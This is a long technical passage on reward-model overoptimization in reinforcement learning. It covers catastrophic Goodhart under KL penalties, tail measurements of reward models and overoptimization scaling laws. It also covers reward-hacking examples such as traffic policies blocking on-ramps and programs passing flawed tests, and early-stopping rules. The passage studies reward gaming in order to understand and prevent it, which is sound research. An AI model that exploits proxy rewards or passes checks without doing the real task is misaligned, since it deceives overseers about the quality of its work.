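The last condition makes the tail of V substantially lighter than the tail of the error. Under these assumptions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches the unconditional mean of V as t grows. Thomas and Kwa announced this result in their 2023 post and proved it in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a year before their work on the KL penalty.

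An output of quality v passes the cutoff if its error is at least t − v, so selection multiplies the density of V at v by a factor proportional to F̄(t − v), where F̄ is now the tail function of the error. A heavy tail is almost flat far out. With the Pareto error and t = 1,000, an output of quality 1 is only 0.3% more likely to pass than one of quality 0, whereas with exponential error it is 2.7 times as likely at any high threshold. Selection therefore hardly changes the distribution of V over its ordinary range. An output could also pass because V supplies nearly the whole score or because V and X are both fairly large, but the proof shows that both cases become negligible. The first is rare because V's tail is too light, and the second because one enormous value is far more likely when the error is subexponential.

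True utility can still improve before it falls back. The next table comes from numerical integration with a standard Gaussian V and the Pareto error.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs kept | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| no selection | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in best-of-n simulations. They tried six combinations of utility and error distributions, with the error either lognormal or Student t. In five, V rose and then began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, where V was also heavy-tailed, V peaked at an n of around 100,000. Neither the cutoff nor best-of-n sampling contains a KL term, so the penalty's formula is not the only source of the problem.

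### What the result assumes

Theorem 3 assumes that the proxy reward has a finite mean and a heavy tail under the reference policy. Corollary 1 also assumes that true utility is light-tailed. Neither requires V and X to be independent, an assumption Kwa considered the weakest part of the 2023 argument.

The finite-mean requirement excludes only worse cases. If U has an infinite mean, the reference policy has an infinite expected reward, so the objective cannot be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Kwa and colleagues also tried a Lévy distribution, whose mean is infinite, in the best-of-n simulations, and V never rose significantly above its starting level.

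The heavy-tail condition is more demanding, and it depends on both the reward model and the reference policy. An output that the reference policy can never produce does no harm under a KL penalty, however high its score, because producing it would make the divergence infinite. The theorem also requires U to have a heavy tail, which a heavy-tailed error does not guarantee. If outputs with enormous positive error had equally enormous negative utility, the two would cancel and U would not have a heavy tail. This can't happen when V has light tails in both directions. For U to stay below u when X exceeds 2u, V would have to be below −u, and the probability of that falls exponentially, while the probability of such a large error falls more slowly. Learned rewards may not have heavy tails in practice, and the ones Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed.

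Light-tailed utility is plausible for a task like summarization, where there is a limit to how much better an excellent summary can be than a decent one. It is less plausible for an agent that earns money, because wealth and investment returns are heavy-tailed. When a commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* asked about heavy-tailed utility, Kwa answered that almost anything could happen at low divergence, including infinite utility with finite error or the reverse. He expects error to have the heavier tail by default, so that the outcome depends mostly on how good the most overrated outputs are. The commenter concluded that effectively nothing can be predicted without independence, which seems right when both tails are heavy.

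### Whether training finds these policies

The theorems prove that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that reinforcement learning finds one. Because the penalized objective has no maximum, many different sequences of policies increase it without limit. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training than that divergence goes to zero. If both grow, true utility could grow too.

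Kwa and colleagues argue that a limit on the divergence makes the bad outcome more likely. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward so much that the model can gain by giving up quality to produce them. In the Pareto example, if V is a standard Gaussian and the limit is 0.5 nats, using the whole limit to improve quality raises V by one point. Using it to produce more outputs that score above 1,000,000 raises the expected proxy reward by about 20,000 points. Their argument is about incentives, and they present it as likely but don't prove it.

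A commenter on Kwa's post objected that training has to sample extreme outputs to learn from them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be easy to spot as outliers. The Pareto table supports the first point. Outputs that score above 10,000 appear once in a trillion samples from the reference policy, and a run that draws a million samples would at first see top scores of around 100. Kwa accepted the criticism and changed his description of the resulting policy from "impossible" to "difficult" to distinguish from the reference policy. He remained concerned about future training methods that optimize more effectively, or whose internal rewards people cannot inspect.

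Training can also reach extreme outputs gradually. Kwa and colleagues found this when they trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They treated an existing reward model as true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL coefficient automatically to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it filled its responses with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

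The model could discover this error one word at a time, because each added "the" made the next step easier to find. The experiment therefore doesn't test an exploit that only a few isolated outputs trigger. Kwa and colleagues also caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward to a fixed range would have prevented it.

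## Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed error

The reward models that researchers have examined mostly give light-tailed scores to ordinary outputs. But this evidence is limited because it comes from few models, concerns the proxy reward U rather than the error X, and barely covers outputs that a language model writes less than once in ten thousand attempts.

### Reading a tail from a sample

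Kwa and colleagues judged the tails of reward samples with two standard diagnostics, the Q-Q plot and the Hill estimator.

A Q-Q (quantile-quantile) plot compares a sample of rewards with a reference distribution by plotting each reward against the reference's typical value at the same rank. If the reference has the right shape, the points form a straight line, whatever the mean and spread of the rewards. An upward bend at the right end means that the sample has a heavier tail than the reference. If the reference is normal, this bend doesn't show that the tail is heavy, because an exponential tail also bends upwards and still counts as light. If the reference is exponential, the slope keeps increasing for a heavy tail, while the points stay straight or bend downwards for a light one.

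The Hill estimator looks for a power law. With the rewards sorted from the largest down, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, it averages the logarithms of the top k values relative to the next one:

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log(xᵢ/xₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to k

As k shrinks and only more extreme values remain, H(k) settles near 1/a if the tail falls like x^(−a) and approaches zero if the tail is light. The next table gives the values of H(k) that very large samples would produce.

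| Part of the sample used | Gaussian | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, x^(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| top 1% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Only the Pareto column stays level. The lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its estimate drifts downwards, so the lack of a plateau rules out a power law but not all heavy tails. The estimator also uses ratios of scores, which depend on the scale's zero point, and that is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 10 points to every exponential score would lower the top-1% estimate from 0.18 to 0.06.

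### Pythia and Starling

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, which had both done reasonably well on RewardBench. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens picked uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat generated by continuing from five random tokens.

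On a normal Q-Q plot, the Pythia model's scores for random tokens lay close to the straight line, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text, apart from a left skew. On an exponential Q-Q plot, these scores curved downwards, and the Hill estimate did not stabilise. Kwa and colleagues interpreted both samples as light-tailed.

Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the exponential Q-Q plot contained an outlier that might have been the start of a heavy tail. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. A true plateau at 0.20 would mean a tail of x^(−5), but the table shows that exponential data can give almost the same estimate. Kwa and colleagues considered the estimate consistent with a light tail. They also gave more weight to the Llama sample, because a chat model is a more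 realistic reference policy than a random token generator. This weighting is right because the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy. However, the theorems also concern a fixed prompt, and none of the sampled text answered a user's request.

### Beyond the reach of sampling

A sample of 16,000 will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to a log(1/q) of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, an excess of about 2.57 over the average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary text. (The paper omits the minus sign from the average, but its final figure implies this excess.) Llama's log-probability of writing that exact sequence is about −1,340.

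A policy that copied Llama 99% of the time and wrote this sequence the other 1% would have

rise in expected reward ≈ 0.01 · 2.57 ≈ 0.026

KL divergence ≈ 0.01 · (1,340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

This is a very poor exchange. If rewards were Gaussian, the best policy at 13.35 nats would raise the average reward by about 5.2 standard deviations. An output is worth exploiting only if its excess is greater than β · log(1/q), which here requires

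β < 2.57/1,340 ≈ 0.002

A penalty of β = 0.1 is about fifty times stronger than that.

The result is weaker evidence about Starling's tail than these numbers suggest, because 1,340 nats is the KL divergence needed to produce one exact text. That is about 10 nats per token, nearly as much as for tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A feature shared by many texts would require much less. If it had the same excess reward, it would be worth exploiting at β = 0.1 as long as Llama produced it more than about once in 145 billion outputs. Sampling covers roughly the first 10 nats of rarity, and the search found a point at 1,340. A flattering phrase or an odd format that raises the score could easily lie in between, where there is almost no evidence.

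Kwa and colleagues could not rule out a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They also say that private reward models may differ from open ones. Heavy-tailed error in OpenAI's reward models could explain the fall in gold scores that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that error and utility were dependent.

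### The tail of U and the tail of X

All of these measurements are of the score U rather than the error X. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is also light-tailed. The inference is valid if very good and very bad outputs are both exponentially rare, because a heavy-tailed X would then make U heavy-tailed too.

Reward scores can be light-tailed even when the error is heavy-tailed, if rare outputs are disastrous. If an agent deletes a company's records once in a million attempts, with a true utility of −1,000,000, and the reward model scores this as −3, the error is +999,997, but nothing in the distribution of scores looks unusual. Kwa and colleagues note that the proxy reward U can be light-tailed while true utility V and error X are both heavy-tailed, but they don't expect this in practice. That seems reasonable for summaries, but less so for agents whose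 mistakes can do great harm. Optimizing the score doesn't favor an output that scores −3, so this failure differs from catastrophic Goodhart. But a KL penalty gives little protection if training accidentally makes such outputs more common. Raising the frequency of the deletion from one in a million to one in ten thousand lowers expected utility by 99 and adds only about 0.0004 nats of KL divergence.

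A heavy-tailed U also doesn't imply a heavy-tailed X, because the heavy tail could come from true utility. Measuring X directly would require knowing the true utility of each output. A gold reward model is an imperfect substitute because it may share the proxy's errors. No published study appears to have measured the tail of X for a learned reward model.

### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) has the closest thing to a recent tail measurement. Li and colleagues took two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, sampled 5,000 completions of each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but in the upper tail the logarithm of the density fell along a parabola, as it does for a Gaussian.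 They held the context fixed, as the theorems require, and examined the high scores specifically, but with 5,000 samples per context they could not measure the tail beyond about the top one in 5,000 outputs.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives indirect evidence about a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. It used this model as the gold model and trained small proxies on its preferences. The gold score improved much as it would if the proxies were choosing among independent Gaussian values, and the formula for that case explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A very heavy upper tail in the gold scores would probably have spoiled this fit.

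Some departures from normality have little bearing on the theorems. *BEACON* (2025), which proposes a rule for when to stop sampling, describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as approximately normal overall, with extreme low outliers on some prompts. Optimizing for high scores avoids those outliers. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether changes in reward models' confidence in their preferences are normally distributed when the inputs are perturbed, and rejected normality for nearly every model. The test combines skewness and kurtosis, so a skewed distribution can fail it even if its tails are light.

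*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does report heavy tails, but it uses the term differently. It computes Hill estimates from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and finds values from light to heavy. Its rewards run from 0 to 1, and its estimator measures how far the top scores fall short of 1. A "heavy" tail therefore means that many responses score near the maximum, which leaves no room for an extreme outlier. The tails still vary between prompts, so a pooled sample can hide a prompt with an unusual tail. Estimating the tail for every prompt takes many responses, since the paper notes that the Hill estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50.

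Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the rewards in their main experiments heavy-tailed artificially. In a separate experiment, they trained a policy to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. With a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Li and colleagues found a Gaussian tail in the same family, but they sampled from an ordinary model, which rarely writes the outputs that the trained policy had moved to. The two results are therefore compatible, and a sample of ordinary outputs can miss high scores that training later reaches. But a distribution can have a heavier tail than a normal distribution without being heavy-tailed, and the experiment doesn't show how the same scores are distributed under the reference policy.

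There appear to be no published tail measurements for language models that act as judges. A judge that grades on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, can't give a score outside that range, so its errors are bounded if true utility is on the same scale.

### Rewards that are heavy-tailed or bounded by nature

Some rewards come from the world rather than a learned model, and their tails may be known in advance. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Such tails are often easy to see in samples. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) compares 10,000 draws from a Gaussian with 10,000 from a Lomax distribution whose tail falls roughly like x^(−1.5). The Gaussian draws spanned less than 10 units, while the Lomax draws included values around 400.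 Sampling would not reveal the problem in this way for a learned reward model whose scores are light-tailed except for a few rare exploits.

When the reward is profit, the heavy tail includes real gains and losses that the developer wants the agent to care about, as well as any recording errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting such a reward to a fixed range would remove the incentive to consider huge gains and losses. For instance, a strategy that gains 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest loses about 9 a day on average. If rewards are limited to between −1 and 1, the same strategy averages 0.98 a day, close to the maximum.

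Pass/fail tests are at the other extreme. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, and its true utility also lies between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply, and a strong enough KL penalty outweighs the reward gained from any exploit. But the tests can still pass bad programs or fail good ones, and a penalty weak enough to allow learning may not help.

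Suppose that on a hard task the reference policy writes a correct program once in 10,000 attempts. One attempt in 100 passes by exploiting a gap in the tests and is worthless. The rest fail but are worth 0.3 each as partial solutions. The best policy at β = 0.1 passes 99.6% of the time. Because every passing program gets the same reward, exploits still outnumber correct programs 100 to 1, and expected true utility falls from 0.30 to 0.01. The largest error is only 1 point, but it occurs on worthless programs.

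## Light-tailed error that depends on quality

Light-tailed error that is independent of quality can't make true utility fall, and the reward models that researchers have examined look mostly light-tailed. Yet overoptimization still occurs in experiments. Kwa and colleagues note this discrepancy and think it probably arises because error and quality are dependent. Outputs with very high reward error may have features that people dislike, so a policy that increases the error would also lose quality. They say more research is needed to understand why high-error outputs are bad.

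### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model instead, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and they held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In their tests, adding one did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy.

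With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, two formulas fit the rise and fall of the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The score is measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the strength of the decline, and both depend on the proxy and the method. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) For best-of-n, a is the initial slope. In the reinforcement-learning formula, a is the gold score at a divergence of 1 nat. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues say it probably fails near that point.

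Setting the derivative to zero locates the peaks.

| Method | Peak at d = | Gold score at the peak | Back to the starting score at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b · e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. The gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also peaks at a far higher divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

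They chose the formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for caution, but the best-of-n formula held up on new data. They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had a smaller coefficient b. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a could be held constant across proxy sizes, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and softened the decline. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

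Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxy's unreliability outside its training data, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length makes them worse. Error then rises as quality falls, so the two are dependent even if no single error is enormous.

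One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

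### Later measurements

Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best penalized policy to express the reward through the policy itself:

U(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so the Z(x) term cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

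In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

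Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't settle the curve's exact shape. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so length alone doesn't explain it.

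Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second and one that favors the reverse. The loss is then lowest when the first two are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by writing each of them half the time, or by almost always writing the third, which appears in no comparison, and the other two equally rarely. They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Most possible texts are worse than what a trained language model normally writes, so moving probability to arbitrary texts would usually lower quality.

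The most recent experiments use generative reward models, language models that write a verdict on two outputs instead of scoring each one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on the votes that short stories received on Reddit. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts. Policies repeatedly wrote pairs of stories, and DPO updated each policy towards the story that the smaller judge chose. Some judges answered directly, while others reasoned first.

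Across eight matched settings, the policies trained with direct judges finished an average of 60 Elo points below their peak, according to the gold judge. With reasoning judges, the average drop was 130 points. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one in about 59% of comparisons with direct judges and 68% with reasoning judges. The peak is the highest of some 47 noisy measurements, which exaggerates the drops, so part of the 60 points may be noise. One policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501, which is harder to attribute to noise.

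With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step runs. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the peak, but they measured divergence instead of training steps and compared only two sizes.

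In one setting with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated them highly. A learned gold standard can therefore miss a loss of quality that readers would notice, and so place the peak too late.

Aouad and colleagues returned to best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly with √(log M), so each further gain required multiplying the data. In their theory's main construction, the proxy reward of an output is its expected true utility given the comparisons. Any policy that chooses outputs using only those comparisons then has the same expected proxy reward and expected true utility. A reward model that corrects for uncertainty in this way may have too little data to help much, but optimizing it does not lower quality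 on average. Average quality falls only if the reward model systematically overrates the outputs that optimization reaches.

### Dependence that produces a rise and then a fall

A simple correlation between error and quality does not produce the hump. If V and X are jointly Gaussian, the best policy under a KL penalty has

rise in E[V] = cov(V, U)/β = (var(V) + cov(V, X))/β

The numerator does not change during optimization, so V moves in the same direction throughout. A negative correlation between V and X can slow the improvement, and a strong enough one makes V fall from the start. V also moves in only one direction under other light-tailed distributions if X is a multiple of V plus independent noise. With light-tailed error, V can therefore rise and then fall only if the dependence between X and V is non-linear.

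There is a general rule for when V turns. Write s = 1/β, so that a larger s means a weaker penalty. The best policy's expected true utility is E[V · e^(sU)]/E[e^(sU)], with both expectations over the reference policy's outputs. Differentiating with respect to s gives

rate of change of E[V] = cov(V, U), with the covariance over the current policy's outputs

V rises as long as higher-scoring outputs from the current policy tend to be better. It peaks when that tendency disappears and falls once higher-scoring outputs tend to be worse.

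The hump can also occur with light-tailed error, as an invented example shows. V is a standard Gaussian, and the reward model scores most outputs perfectly but mediocre ones erratically. If V is between −2 and −1, X is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 2; otherwise X is zero. That range of V contains 13.6% of the reference policy's outputs. Optimization here means keeping only the outputs with a proxy reward of at least t. The following figures come from numerical integration.

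| Threshold t | Share of outputs kept | Share of those from the erratic band | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 6% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 17% | 9% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 22% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 60% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | 94% | −0.97 |

At low thresholds, most of the outputs that pass are good. At a threshold of 4, an accurately scored output passes only if it is at least 4 standard deviations better than average, and only about 3 outputs in 100,000 are. An output from the band needs an error of at least 5 to 6, depending on its quality, which is 2.5 to 3 standard deviations of its noise. About 52 outputs in 100,000 are in the band and have a large enough error to pass. As the threshold rises further, nearly every output that passes comes from the band, and the mean of V among them approaches −1.

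The KL penalty gives the same pattern. As β falls from 2 to 1, 0.67 and 0.5, the expected V of the best policy is 0.43, 0.72, 0.53 and −0.60, while its expected proxy reward rises from 0.62 to 5.78. The error has finite exponential moments of every order, so it violates only the independence condition of the favorable result.

Conventional checks would not reveal the problem. The average error is zero at every level of quality, so V and X are uncorrelated. The correlation between the proxy reward and true utility is 0.80 on the reference policy's outputs.

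Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote to show that independence can't be replaced by the assumption that error averages zero at every level of quality. Their V is also a standard Gaussian, and their error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. They say that the mean of V goes to 0 as the threshold rises, which is its average in the band before selection, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1. An output in the band passes a threshold t only if its error is at least t − V, and a Gaussian tail falls so steeply that at high thresholds nearly all the outputs that pass have V close to 1. The convergence is slow, and the mean is still about 0.96 at a threshold of 100. The correction doesn't affect their argument, because the mean of V stays bounded, whereas with independent error of the same kind it would grow without limit.

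The errors are the same size in both examples, which differ only in where the erratic band lies. Optimization ends with slightly above-average outputs when the reward model is erratic on average outputs, and with poor outputs when it is erratic on poor ones.

### A correlation that optimization destroys

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. They wanted to exclude cases in which the proxy was never reasonable. Optimizing the negative of true utility makes things worse, for instance, but nobody would call that a hacked proxy. Their definition has two parts, both relative to a reference policy:

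- A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with true utility is r, with r > 0, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has lower expected true utility than the reference policy.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the action is the whole response, so r is corr(U, V) on the reference policy's outputs. r can be good even when errors are arbitrarily large on outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. The definition also pools all prompts, so part of the correlation can come from easy prompts on which every response scores well. That part doesn't help a policy choose between responses to the same prompt.

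This criterion is stricter than the one for overoptimization, which begins as soon as V falls from its peak. In the invented example, selection at a threshold of 3 causes overoptimization but not reward hacking, because the mean of V is still above its starting level of zero. Selection at a threshold of 4 causes both. Catastrophic Goodhart does not count as reward hacking if true utility returns to the reference policy's level without falling below it.

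Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the true objective was to shorten everyone's commute and the proxy was average speed. The two correlate when people drive normally. A policy trained on average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic stayed fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. In another environment, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In the chatbot environment, a larger reward model served as the true utility and a smaller one as the proxy.

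| Environment | True utility of the reference policy | True utility after optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The proxy was correlated with true utility under the reference policy in all five, and in all five the correlation broke down under optimization. The figures are medians of five training runs with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. (Laidlaw and colleagues go on to use r to set the strength of a chi-squared penalty.)

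The chatbot result suggests that the error depends on V, whether or not it is heavy-tailed. If error is independent of V, selecting for a high proxy reward never takes V below its starting level, even when the error is heavy-tailed. Here V fell well below that level. This evidence is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning changes a policy in ways that selection by score does not. The larger reward model is also an imperfect measure of V, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

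If the reference policy's better responses to a prompt tend to score higher, the covariance rule guarantees that the first small step of KL-penalized optimization raises V. How long the improvement lasts depends on outputs that this initial correlation barely reflects. Accuracy on a fixed test set has the same limitation. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

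## Early stopping and its reliance on a trustworthy signal

Early stopping works only if the developer can locate the peak of true utility. Its four common forms differ in how the peak is located.

| Form | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed number of steps | When true utility peaked in a comparable run |
| Stop at a KL budget | The divergence at which true utility peaks, for this reward model and training method |
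| Cap n in best-of-n sampling | The n at which true utility peaks |
| Stop when a held-out measure falls | That the measure falls when true utility does |

A limit on training steps often acts as an indirect limit on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This relationship depends on the learning rate and other settings, so a step limit from one run may not suit another. KL budgets don't transfer between training methods either, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

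A developer who stops can also collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs, train a new reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to k such rounds, each covering an equal share of the total distance d:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Under this formula, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high as with a single round. The calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients a and b, and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become too short, but they did not test it.

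### A KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of several strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner, and the gold score leveled off with it. They call this effect "akin to early stopping" in the text and "equivalent" in a figure caption. The weaker wording is safer, because they warn twice that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

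At a given divergence, penalized runs reached higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, but their gold scores were no better, so judged by the gold scores, all of the extra proxy reward was error.

Even in the unpenalized runs, PPO discouraged each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which also slowed the drift away from the original model. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

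If the result holds more widely, choosing β amounts to choosing a stopping point. With the penalty, the developer doesn't have to halt the run, but β must still be large enough for the policy to settle before true utility peaks.

### A stopping rule based on the angle between two rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that requires an upper limit on how much the proxy reward and true utility can differ, but no measurement of true utility during training.

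Their setting is an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing from a finite number of actions, such as a robot on a grid. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t), summed over t

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of η(s, a) times the reward for that state and action. We can therefore treat each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction, and a policy's expected total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

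The possible points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues project both rewards onto this space and measure the angle θ between them, which is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the polytope, it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and true utility rises as long as θ is less than 90°. Eventually the probability of some action falls to zero and the path reaches a face. The path then continues along the face, at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The angle between the path and the direction of true utility can now be as large as φ + θ. If it exceeds 90°, true utility falls while the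 proxy reward keeps rising.

As the path meets more faces, φ can only increase, so each unit of distance brings less proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as the stopping signal. Training should stop at the first policy for which

(gain in proxy reward at the next step) / (distance moved at the next step) < sin θ · ‖U‖

where ‖U‖ is the length of the projected proxy reward. The left side equals cos φ · ‖U‖, so the rule stops training once φ exceeds 90° − θ. (The pseudocode in the paper's first version prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

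For example, let θ be 30° and let both rewards have length 1. Training should stop when the proxy gains less than 0.5 per unit of distance. Along a face at 45° to the proxy, the proxy gains 0.71 and true utility gains at least cos 75°, or 0.26, so training can continue. Along a face at 70°, the proxy gains 0.34 and true utility could change by cos 100°, or −0.17, so training should stop. If true utility lies on the other side of the proxy, it would gain cos 40°, or 0.77, along the same face. The proxy gains 0.34 either way, so the rule stops training in both cases to avoid the possible loss.

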